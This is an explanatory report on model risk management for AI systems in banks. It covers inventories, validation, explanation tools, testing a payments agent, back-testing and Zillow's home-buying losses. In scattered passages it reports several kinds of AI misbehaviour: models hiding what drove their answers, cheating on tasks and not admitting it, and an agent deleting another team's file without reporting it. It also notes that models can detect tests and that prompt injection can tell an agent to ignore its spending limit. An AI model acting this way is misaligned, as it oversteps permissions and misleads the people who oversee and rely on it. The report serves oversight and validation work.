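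The weakness of the OCC's approach is that it ranks the spreadsheet last, even though the spreadsheet's $20 million error equals a third of what the agent spends in a year. Accountants who review the spreadsheet may still accept the assumption about losses. A cautious bank would therefore rank its systems both ways and give each one the higher of its two ranks.

The amount the agent is allowed to spend is a better measure of its worst-case exposure than the amount it usually spends. It normally pays about $240,000 a day, but if it can process 500 invoices an hour at up to $10,000 each, a fraudster with enough fake invoices could extract $5 million in an hour. The bank can reduce this exposure by capping payments at $400,000 a day, without changing the AI model.

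Many banks' ranking methods would miss a change in what a system may do on its own. In PwC's survey, 82% of institutions ranked their models. Most of these used a decision tree, and about a quarter used a scorecard. PwC's sample scorecard gives 40% of the weight to use in regulatory or financial reporting, 30% to exposure and 30% to complexity. AI use makes up a fifth of the complexity score, or 6% of the total weight. No item covers what a system may do on its own, so if a bank let a payments agent send payments that it had previously only prepared for approval, the agent's score would stay the same.

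Ranking also leaves many models in the top group. In a later survey, RMA found that banks had a mean of 175 models each, split almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk, which puts almost sixty in the high-risk group at an average bank. Adding agents to this group will give each validator more work unless the bank hires more validators or moves other models to a lower group.

### When many functions share one AI model

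The agencies warn about models that share assumptions, data or methods. This warning applies most strongly to functions that run on the same AI model, because they share all three.

Suppose a bank uses one company's language model to run its payments agent, summarize loan applicants' bank statements, answer complaints, draft reports on suspicious transactions and search its internal policies. After an update, the model sometimes reads negative numbers, which accountants write in parentheses, as positive. The payments agent starts paying credit notes as though they were invoices. A summary for a loan officer lists a $4,000 business loss as income. Each department notices a few odd errors but has no reason to suspect that the others have them too.

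Separate entries for functions that share a model hide the risk that they will all fail together. If each of five functions has a 2% chance per year of a serious fault that costs $3 million, and they use unrelated models whose faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The chance of all five failing in the same year is 0.02⁵, or roughly one in 300 million. If every fault instead comes from a shared model, the chance of any fault falls to 2%, but a fault affects all five functions and costs the bank $15 million.

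The expected loss is $300,000 a year in both cases. From five entries that each show an expected loss of $60,000, a director couldn't tell whether the bank faced steady small losses or a rare large one. Most banks will be somewhere between these extremes, because each function has its own instructions and data, which cause separate faults.

A bank can show the connection by giving the shared model its own entry and linking it to every function that uses it. The entry should rank at least as high as the most important of those functions, and higher if the bank could not run several of them without it. The 2011 list of fields already includes a model's underlying components, which may be other models. For AI, the bank has to record the underlying model as well as the product's brand name, because products from two competing suppliers may run on the same model, and a backup system that shares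 its model with the main system offers little protection.

No American supervisor currently asks for a measure of aggregate AI risk. The April guidance recommends looking at aggregate risk but excludes generative and agentic AI, and the OCC states that its examiner framework does not imply any requirement to aggregate AI risk. The board would have to ask for this measure itself. It could usefully ask how many important functions would stop or go wrong if a particular AI model failed.

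### How long the lists are

The best recent figures come from Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025), which covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Small banks listed an average of 58 models, medium-sized banks 132, and large banks (those with more than €100 billion in assets) 365. These averages leave out the largest outliers, including six large banks with between 1,205 and 3,774 models each. If all of the roughly 31 large banks in the sample answered the question, counting those six would double the large-bank average to about 750.

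The trend is harder to establish. Deloitte states in its summary that numbers have stabilized since 2023 for banks of every size, but the body of the survey describes a large increase at large banks. In 2023 Deloitte reported averages of 70, 150 and 300, so the large banks' figure has risen by about a fifth while the other two have fallen. An undated edition of Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey*, apparently from 2021, gives 650 for large banks. Inventories are unlikely to have halved and then grown again. Different banks answered each time, a few very long lists can move the average, and banks count models differently. One bank may list a whole credit rating system as a single model, while another lists each formula within it.

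Asking banks how their own number of models has changed avoids some of these problems. Moody's reports on a survey of 79 practitioners in early 2026 in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*. Every bank said its number of models had grown over the previous two years. The increase was more than 50% for 9% of retail banks, 16% of commercial banks and 17% of investment banks. Moody's sells software for managing inventories, so it has an interest in growth, but an increase is believable. Some of the growth may come from banks listing models they already had.

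### What the lists leave out

Three-quarters of the banks in Deloitte's survey had listed at least 75% of their models, and the rest had listed fewer or did not know. Yet 90% of the banks agreed that their inventory holds all information about their models in one place. Even the three-quarters figure may be too high, since a bank has to guess how many models it has not found.

Model risk management is most likely to cover the models that determine a bank's capital, because supervisors ask about them. Many banks leave out models for procurement, human resources, marketing and cyber risk. The payments agent belongs to procurement, so it would come under one of the departments with the least practice at reporting models. Of the banks that use machine learning or other AI, 24% leave those models out of their framework altogether.

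Some tools are missing from the list because the people who use them don't think of them as models. For example, an analyst might build an agent to chase late payments, colleagues copy it, and a year later the department depends on it. In UK Finance's *Will you be caught out by PRA SS1/23?*, Simon Axon of the software company Teradata says that banks may have thousands of less visible models besides their well-documented capital models. Axon suggests tracing where the bank's data goes to find the models that use it. Teradata sells tools for this problem, but the suggestion is sensible with or without them.

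Other systems enter the bank through updates to software it already has. Suppose that in 2022 the bank bought an invoice-processing program that only stored and sorted documents. In 2026 an update adds an AI feature that approves small invoices. A model owner would have to report the change, but this program has none because it was not a model when the bank bought it. The purchasing department will not review it again until the contract expires. To catch such changes, the bank can require suppliers to announce new AI features and to deliver them switched off. The bank also has to list suppliers' models, which 20% of the institutions in PwC's survey did not do.

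An inventory can also list a system but omit most of its uses. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots". A bank might list such a bot once, as a low-risk office assistant, because it was first used to summarize meetings. If employees then find forty uses for it, including checking customers' identity documents and drafting credit refusals, the entry still describes the software accurately but no longer helps the bank judge the risk.

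The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) calls this kind of mistake "under-classification". In its example from the early 2000s, investors and regulators gave the same low-risk label to two kinds of AAA-rated investment, ordinary corporate bonds and complicated mortgage products. Giving forty jobs one label has a similar effect, because the riskiest jobs then get only as much scrutiny as the safest.

The 2011 guidance offers a partial solution. Any variation of a model that needs its own validation gets a separate entry, cross-referenced to the others. A general-purpose system would therefore have one entry for the shared AI model and one for each job, with each job having its own owner, permissions and rank. Ten systems with forty jobs each would add 400 entries, more than the average large bank in Deloitte's survey has in total. But most could be very short. The entry for summarizing meetings, for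 example, needs little more than an owner and a note of what would raise its rank, such as permission to send the summaries to customers.

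## Validating a system that reviewers cannot fully understand

Validators learn from the inventory that a system exists and how closely to examine it. They also have to establish whether it works before the bank starts using it. They can check the reasoning behind a credit score's formula as well as its results, but they have to judge a large language model almost entirely by its results, because not even its developers can fully explain how it arrives at an answer.

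### Testing a credit score before its first use

Before launch, validators spend most of their effort on conceptual soundness, or whether a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Suppose a bank has fitted a new credit score to the records of 40,000 past loans. The validators begin with the developers' documents, which should state the purpose of the score, the theory behind it and the alternatives the developers considered. A validator might ask why a borrower counts as in default after 90 days rather than 60, or why an extra $1,000 of debt adds the same risk at every income. The FDIC text of the 2011 guidance calls for choices consistent with published research and sound industry practice, so a validator can question an unusual choice without first proving it wrong.

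A harder problem with the data is that all 40,000 loans went to applicants whom the bank had approved, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid. The score may therefore be too optimistic about people who resemble those rejected. Developers sometimes use another lender's records as a substitute for the missing data. Under the 2011 text, they had to identify and justify any such substitute and analyze how far the borrowers in it differed from the bank's own customers, so that users would know the score's limits.

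Validators then run the formula. In a sensitivity test, they change an input slightly and see whether the output moves by a sensible amount. If an applicant's estimated default probability rises from 8.0% to 8.1% when her income falls by $100, nothing is wrong. If it jumps to 12.5%, past the cut-off of 11.8%, the bank would refuse her a loan because her income fell by $100, and the developers have to explain the jump. Changing several inputs together can expose interactions that changing one at a time would miss.

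A stress test uses extreme inputs, such as an income of zero or $10 million, to find where the score stops making sense. One common fault involves missing data. If the bank's records use 999,999 for "income unknown", the formula may treat the applicant as very rich and therefore very safe.

Benchmarking compares the score with another model's. Suppose the validators run 10,000 old applications through both the new score and a credit bureau's score, and the two lead to different decisions on 600 of them. The validators then read a sample of the 600 to find out why. The new score may be right, since the bureau's score is also a prediction. Close agreement would be limited evidence that the new score is accurate, because both scores may rest on the same faulty records.

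If validators found significant deficiencies, the 2011 text allowed the bank to use the model only under very tight constraints, or not at all, until the deficiencies were fixed. A bank that lacked the data for a full validation could still use the model if it told users and senior management and added other controls. In 2026 the FDIC and the other agencies added "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validation is complete. They still recommend limits or closer monitoring in such cases, but a department that wants a new model can nearly always describe its need as urgent.

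### Understanding a model or measuring it

In 2011 the agencies wanted documentation detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. A formula with twelve weighted inputs is easy to document this way. A machine-learning score may consist of 500 decision trees, each sorting applicants into up to 64 groups. The bank could print a complete and accurate list of all 32,000 groups, but no reader could tell from it why self-employed applicants score badly.

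The 2026 text no longer mentions the unfamiliar reader. The FDIC and the other agencies now accept that, for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. This is realistic, because under the old wording a bank that wanted to use machine learning was likely to produce long documents that explained little.

A person who understands why a formula works can often predict where it will fail, for example in a recession unlike any in the data. Reviewers lose some of that foresight when they rely on interpretability measures, which describe what a model does with cases someone has tried, and benchmarking, which shows only whether two models agree. The allowance does not formally cover generative and agentic AI, but a bank that validates them has hardly any other kind of evidence to use.

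### How feature attribution works

The most common interpretability measures for credit models are feature attributions, which divide a single output among the inputs. A loan officer can see how much of an applicant's estimated risk comes from debts and how much from payment history. American lenders have a legal reason to want this, since they must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Researchers call these methods "post hoc" because they work on a finished model and leave it unchanged.

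Suppose a score uses only two facts about an applicant and produces these default probabilities:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 5% | 8% |
| Missed payment | 9% | 20% |

The estimate is 20% for an applicant with high debt and a missed payment, and 5% for an applicant with neither. The method divides the 15-point difference between the two factors by averaging what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. If the debt is added first, it raises the estimate by 3 points, and the missed payment then adds 12. If the missed payment is added first, it raises the estimate by 4 points, and the debt then adds 11. The debt therefore accounts for (3 + 11)/2, or 7 points, and the missed payment for (4 + 12)/2, or 8 points.

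The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this averaging in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. A popular program called SHAP applies it to models. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so for most kinds of model SHAP estimates the averages from a sample.

Paying off the debt would lower the estimate by 11 points, from 20% to 9%, but the applicant might conclude from the result that it would lower it by only 7. Eight of the 15 points come from the combination of high debt and a missed payment, and the method splits those points evenly between the two factors without showing that the combination matters.

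The answer also depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If that person has high debt but no missed payment, the missed payment accounts for all 12 points of the difference and the debt for none. Both explanations are accurate, so a validator has to check which comparison the developers chose and whether it suits the purpose.

### How reliable the explanations are

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research organization FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools on consumer credit models. The tests covered tools from seven companies and models ranging from a simple regression to neural networks. To check an explanation, the researchers changed the inputs that a tool had named as reasons for a refusal, and measured whether the estimated risk moved further than when they changed inputs at random. Some tools reliably identified important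 inputs, even in complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended partly on how people set up and used the tools.

The developers of the models in these tests had nothing to hide. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) examined a model designed to deceive. SHAP and LIME, a similar method, feed a model altered versions of an applicant, many of which could not exist in real life. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that could recognize these artificial cases. It judged real loan applicants by gender alone but applied a harmless rule to the artificial ones. LIME's explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless rule, while SHAP was harder to fool. A bank has little reason to disguise its own model this way, but a supplier that wants to pass a fairness review might.

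*Managing explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, comes from the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises supervisors around the world. The paper warns that current explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. It nevertheless proposes that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks add safeguards. Where a model determines how much capital a bank needs, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of exposure or set a floor under its output.

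A capital floor works even if no one can explain the model. If the standard method gives a capital requirement of $100 million and the floor is 75%, the bank must hold at least $75 million, even if its AI model calculates $60 million. A daily cap on what a payments agent may spend works the same way. Both limit the damage from the system's errors but don't help anyone detect them.

### Asking the system for its reasons

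Feature attribution works better for a score with 20 inputs than for a language model that reads a 3,000-word contract, because few of the contract's words matter on their own. Reviewers can ask the language model to explain itself instead, but its fluent English can make the explanation seem more reliable than it is.

Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested such explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and picked out the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Both models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin,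 2026) reported on a test of five leading models by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

A validator should therefore treat the system's reasons as claims to test. Suppose the payments agent reports that it paid for 100 chairs because the delivery note listed 100. The validator changes the note to 80 and runs the case again. If the agent still pays for 100, it was not relying on the note. The log might also show that the agent never opened the note. Neither check requires access to the model's inner workings.

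Researchers who have that access have become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has turned toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months, partly because it has to investigate cases where AI systems misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

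Some methods partly reveal how a model works. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and expects such techniques to make unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so someone who reads only the output sees less of the reasoning behind it.

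A translation of this kind would itself need validation, and a bank that uses a model through the supplier's online service normally can't run such tools. Its validators could wait years for a full explanation. If the bank wants to use the system in the meantime, the validators have to base their approval on tests.

### Testing a language model

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC examiner framework lets American banks adjust the scope, frequency and independence of validation based on a system's consequences, how fast it changes and how much its answers vary. Variable answers would seem to call for more testing, but a bank could cite them as a reason to skip a test it finds awkward. The framework does suggest that uses with higher consequences may warrant "more independent validation" (OCC, 2026).

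Validators rely mainly on a test set, a collection of cases whose correct answers people have already worked out. For the payments agent, they might draw 300 past invoices at random from records the developers have not used. They would add a separate batch of difficult cases, including duplicates, credit notes and a forged invoice with a changed bank account.

Suppose the agent handles all 300 ordinary invoices correctly. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have roughly a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰), so the validators can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. At 60 invoices a day for 250 working days, a 1% error rate would mean 150 wrong payments a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the validators would need about 3,000 invoices without an error.

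Summaries of bank statements are harder to mark as right or wrong than payments are, and few banks will pay people to read thousands of them. A second language model can grade the summaries, but then the bank is relying on one opaque system to check another. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto et al., 2024) proposes adjusting the automated grades to match human judgments. For example, if people reject a fifth of the summaries that received the grader's top mark, the validators know how much to discount that mark.

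A language model can also give different answers to the same question. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models repeatedly on financial tasks, including runs with the setting that is meant to remove randomness. Two small models produced the same output every time. The largest, with 120 billion parameters, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. The test measured consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer, but inconsistent output makes a system harder to validate.

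Suppose the agent mistakes a particular credit note for an invoice in one run out of five. A single run has an 80% chance of missing the fault. Five runs reduce that chance to 33%, and twenty runs to about 1%. But repeated runs cannot replace a larger test set. Running 300 invoices ten times each gives 3,000 results but still tests the agent on only 300 invoices.

The older tests carry over with some changes. In a sensitivity test, validators can reword an invoice or reorder its lines, neither of which should affect the payment. In a stress test, they can submit a blank page, a 400-page invoice, or an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to ignore its spending limit. These tests are less useful if the system can detect that it is being tested.

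Validators can also approve a system for limited use. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that banks generally keep guardrails around generative and agentic AI and involve people in the work. The OCC expects banks may extend these systems to "material financial decisions", and lists lack of explainability and validation among the challenges.

Under a limited approval, the payments agent could prepare payments while the accounts staff check and send them. At 60 invoices a day, this would give the validators the 3,000 cases they need in 50 working days, at little extra cost. But the staff have to compare each payment with the documents, because if they approve everything by habit, the bank won't know how many of the 3,000 payments were wrong.

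### Comparing suppliers on the same tests

A bank choosing between AI models can also consult public benchmarks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 17 of them, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes that benchmark's 25 scenarios, set in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

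OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The version matters as much as the supplier, so a validator who looks up only the company's name could easily be misled. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of all, at 62.8%.

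Small differences between models should not decide a purchase, because the results are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also changes with the benchmark. Google's newest models were among the strongest on the benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The payments agent opens documents from outsiders all day, so its validators should probably give this benchmark more weight than the one on cheating.

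Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores more credible, but it also prevents a bank from checking how closely the tasks resemble its own. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The tracker is a good way to draw up a shortlist, but it can't replace the bank's own tests, because the published rates don't measure how an agent will perform with that bank's suppliers, instructions and permissions.

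### Systems the bank buys

Banks already bought many of their models in 2011, and the agencies set out what they should obtain from suppliers. The agencies' 2026 text covers this more briefly and in gentler terms. The table compares the two texts with what a bank can usually get when it uses a leading AI model through the supplier's online service.

| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text | Leading AI model |
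|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Supplier explains components, design and intended use | Bank develops an understanding of the design | Published description with few technical details |
| Development data | Bank obtains information and assesses whether the data represent its situation | Bank develops an understanding of the data | General description |
| Tests and limits | Supplier provides test results and states limitations | Bank develops an understanding of performance | Supplier's published tests, plus any the bank runs |
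| Code | Bank may lack full access and rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarking | Bank may receive no code, data or methodology | No access to the model's code or parameters |
| Loss of the supplier | Bank has a contingency plan | No mention | Bank has to make its own plan |

Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for suppliers' models as "streamlined". They are also easier to meet, since a bank can claim to understand a model without obtaining any particular document from the supplier. The older text was limited too, because the agencies could tell banks what to demand but could not make a software company comply. A bank's only real threat was to buy elsewhere, and that threat is weak if the few companies with the best AI models all disclose about the same amount.

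A bank can gain more access by choosing an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters. The bank can then keep the version it tested for as long as it likes, and its validators can examine the model's internal activity. But validators can't tell how the model works just by reading its billions of parameters, and developers often publish little about the training data. The bank also has to weigh this access against the better performance of the leading closed models.

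With a closed model, the main document available to a buyer is the system card, in which the developer reports its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes sections on data and training, biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and safeguards. A bank could not run most of these tests itself, but some are directly useful to it, such as those on "blocker deception", in which a model does not report that something stopped it from doing its work. The accounts staff need to know, for example, if the payments agent can't open a delivery note.

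Other parts of a developer's documentation matter less to a bank. The bank's validators learn nothing about a model's credit notes from a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers also decide what to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded of his company's model cards and risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

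Outside evaluators could reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Banks would not get this access, but they could read whatever the evaluators publish, though it would still concern the developer's conduct and models in general. In 2011 the agencies expected banks to validate "their own use" of products they bought, and no outsider can do that without the bank's documents and instructions.

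Validators can help the board by stating the evidence for each of their conclusions. For the payments agent, the bank's own tests might show that it pays the right amounts. The evidence that it resists hidden instructions might come partly from Gray Swan's benchmark, and the only evidence that the supplier does not train new models on the bank's invoices would be the contract. If an important conclusion depends entirely on the supplier's assurances, the validators can test it themselves or restrict the agent to work in which an error would do little harm.

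## Comparing decisions with results and watching for change

Tests before launch show how a system handles cases that validators have chosen. Once the bank is using the system, validators can also compare its outputs with actual results, which is called outcomes analysis. The best-known form is back-testing, which means checking a model's forecasts against results from a period that the developers did not use to build it. Banks have long back-tested value-at-risk, a measure of possible trading losses.

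### Back-testing a trading model

Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects its trading positions to exceed only rarely. If the 99% one-day figure is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. Banks often calculate it by applying the price changes of each of the past 500 trading days to today's positions, ranking the 500 results and taking roughly the fifth-largest loss. The figure does not show how much the bank would lose on a worse day.

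A day on which the loss exceeds the figure is an "exception". A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model should produce about 2.5 exceptions a year. *Internal models approach*, published by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, puts a model with up to four exceptions in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The zone affects how much capital the bank needs, because supervisors multiply the bank's risk measure by 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and 2.00 in the red zone. They may also forbid a model in the red zone.

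By chance, a correct model can fall in the amber zone and a faulty one can stay out of it. The table uses probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assume that each day's result is independent of the others.

| Share of days on which losses really exceed the figure | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Below 0.1% |
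| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would reject about 11% of correct models each year and accept 44% of models whose exceptions were twice as frequent as they should be. Raising the cut-off to ten would accept nearly all the correct models, but also 97% of those faulty ones. Because no single cut-off avoids both mistakes, the Basel Committee added the amber zone, in which supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model before they act.

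The count doesn't show when the exceptions happened. Four exceptions spread over a year are unremarkable, but four in one week suggest the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. The FDIC text of the 2011 guidance therefore recommends looking for clusters. The Basel rules also treat a day with missing data as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing the data for a bad day. A bank could sensibly apply the same rule to missing entries in an AI agent's logs.

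### Testing an AI system's decisions

The same arithmetic works for any decision that people can mark as right or wrong. Suppose a bank tolerates a 1% error rate in its payments agent, and the accounts staff check 250 randomly chosen payments a month. Five errors would be a reason to investigate but not proof that the agent has become worse. Checking 1,000 payments would give a clearer answer. The bank should then expect ten errors, and the amber zone would begin at 15. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of a green result would be about 10% with 1,000 payments, compared with 44% with 250.

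Often the staff find no errors. They can then estimate an upper bound on the failure rate with the calculation that validators used for the 300 test invoices, which works for any number of cases, n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n for large samples. It is about 1% with 300 cases and about 22% with 12. The payments agent handles 300 invoices in a week, but a system that sets branch budgets once a month would need 25 years to make 300 decisions.

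The cases also have to be comparable and largely independent. A system may price 300 loans in one week, but all the borrowers face the same economy. If none of them defaults, the bank has learned very little about how the system prices loans before a recession.

Another difficulty is that a decision need not come with a forecast. If a credit score gives each of 1,000 borrowers an 8% probability of default, validators can check whether about 80 of them default. An agent that charges each of them 9% interest makes no forecast, so a default could reflect a bad decision or bad luck. The bank can require the agent to record what it expects from each decision, such as the probability of default and the profit. Validators can then test those forecasts, but they should also check that the agent's decisions are consistent with them.

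Loan results can take a year or more to arrive. For models with long horizons, the FDIC text recommends "early warning" measures that begin very shortly after launch. A lender might track how many borrowers miss their first payment. If the share rises from 1% to 3%, the lender can investigate months before most of the defaults occur. These measures supplement back-testing rather than replace it, because some borrowers pay on time at first and default later.

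A board can barely test rare strategic decisions, such as acquisitions, this way. If 3 of 12 acquisitions fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 5% to 57%, which fits either an excellent adviser or a terrible one. The 12 deals will also differ in size, market and timing, and directors may disagree about which ones failed. A board can test some of the forecasts behind a deal, such as how many customers will leave, but it has to judge the decision itself mainly by the reasoning given for it.

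### Monitoring between tests

Outcomes analysis can detect a problem only after results are known. Before then, ongoing monitoring can reveal changes that could make a system less reliable. One such change is data drift, in which new inputs no longer resemble those used to build or test the system.

For example, a bank may have fitted its credit score to records in which 10% of borrowers were self-employed, and now find that 25% of applicants are. Many banks measure such shifts with a population stability index. For each group, they multiply the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, then add the results. Here the index is 0.15 × ln(25/10) − 0.15 × ln(75/90), or about 0.16. A common rule of thumb is to look into values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major change.

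The index only measures who is applying. In a recession, the mix of applicants may stay the same while each group becomes more likely to default, and the bank will need loan results to detect that. For a payments agent, drift might mean that suppliers start sending invoices in a new format or language.

Process verification checks that every component still works as designed. If a data supplier starts reporting monthly incomes instead of yearly ones, an applicant who earns $60,000 a year will appear to earn $5,000, and the bank will reject her even though its formula is sound. Under the 2011 text, banks were also to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change. An agent's written instructions and permissions need the same protection, since changing a sentence of the instructions can affect the agent's behavior as much as changing the code.

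Before replacing a model, a bank can run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual results, which the FDIC text calls parallel outcomes analysis. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. Suppose two versions of the payments agent process the same 1,000 invoices and disagree on 30. Staff find that the new version was right on 21 of the 30 and the old one on 9. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably better.

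Parallel runs are harder when an agent deals with people. Only one version can email a supplier to ask for a corrected invoice, so the bank never learns how the supplier would have answered the other version. The bank can compare the two versions' first steps, but it can't always tell how the case would have ended under each.

People override a model when they ignore, change or reverse its output. In 2011 the agencies treated overrides as signs that the model was not working as intended or had limitations, and wanted banks to track the results. Suppose a model rejects 100 loan applicants, estimating that each has a 15% chance of defaulting. Loan officers approve them anyway, and only six default. If the estimates were right, the chance of so few defaults would be less than 1%. The officers evidently know something that the model leaves out, and the developers should find out what it is.

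A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the system may be very good or the staff may have stopped checking. A second reviewer can find out which by examining a sample of unchanged decisions. Overrides can also be one-sided. The FDIC text warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so a loan officer on commission may question refusals far more often than approvals.

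The FDIC and its fellow agencies kept outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring in 2026 but no longer describe process verification, parallel comparisons or the analysis of overrides. A bank that wants instructions for these checks has to use the older text.

### Zillow's home-buying program

Zillow, an American real estate website, shows what can happen when a company changes its prices faster than results come in. It was not a bank, so the 2011 guidance did not apply to it. In April 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and resold them. Zillow aimed to earn money mainly from fees, which required many sales, and in 2019 its chief executive set a goal of 5,000 homes a month.

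Zillow combined algorithms with human judgment to price homes. According to the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), the process usually started with the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's current value. Pricing experts adjusted it, and other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. After an inspection, Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer on some homes, without a pricing expert.

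Zillow's chief analytics officer said in February 2021 that homes whose owners had refused its offer later sold for within 1% of that offer. This comparison was a weak test of the prices Zillow paid for the homes it bought, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. A company whose offers are right on average can therefore still overpay for the homes it buys.

Comparing returns with their target also gave a clear warning. Zillow wanted its return on each home to stay within 2% of zero. Before interest, it earned about 6.7% in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.5% in the first quarter of 2021, partly because house prices were rising fast. A former employee quoted in the complaint said the company concluded that it was "under-modeling" the rise. Its offers were too low, and it was missing its target for purchases.

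In the spring of 2021 Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with its main competitor. The complaint cites a Wall Street Journal report that automatic add-ons, one of which could add as much as 7%, "routinely overruled" the analysts who confirmed prices. In this account, managers who wanted to buy more homes had the software override the experts. It is unclear how far Zillow's experts had been allowed to depart from the algorithm.

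According to allegations summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), Zillow raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August. Some increase was reasonable, given the earlier results. But if nothing else had changed since the first quarter, increases of that size would have turned a 5.5% return into something between a 1.5% gain and a 2.5% loss. That left little room for home prices to rise more slowly than before. The 2011 guidance called for adjustments to be conservative and independently reviewed, and raising offers to gain market share is the opposite of conservative.

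Zillow's home purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, according to the court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) filed with its appeal to the Supreme Court. Investors claimed, according to the same rulings, that Zillow cut back repairs and paid contractors less, so many contractors turned down work and unfinished homes piled up. In the third quarter of 2021, the company bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so it learned the result of one purchase for about every three new ones it made.

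Zillow stopped making new purchases in October, blaming the backlog. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had not finished buying. The home-buying division lost $422 million before tax in that quarter.

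Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting. Its chief executive said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated", and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the problem was predicting prices six months or more ahead. The investors blamed the add-ons and accused Zillow of crediting better models for growth that the add-ons had produced. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the case. If the court approves the settlement, no trial will decide which account is right.

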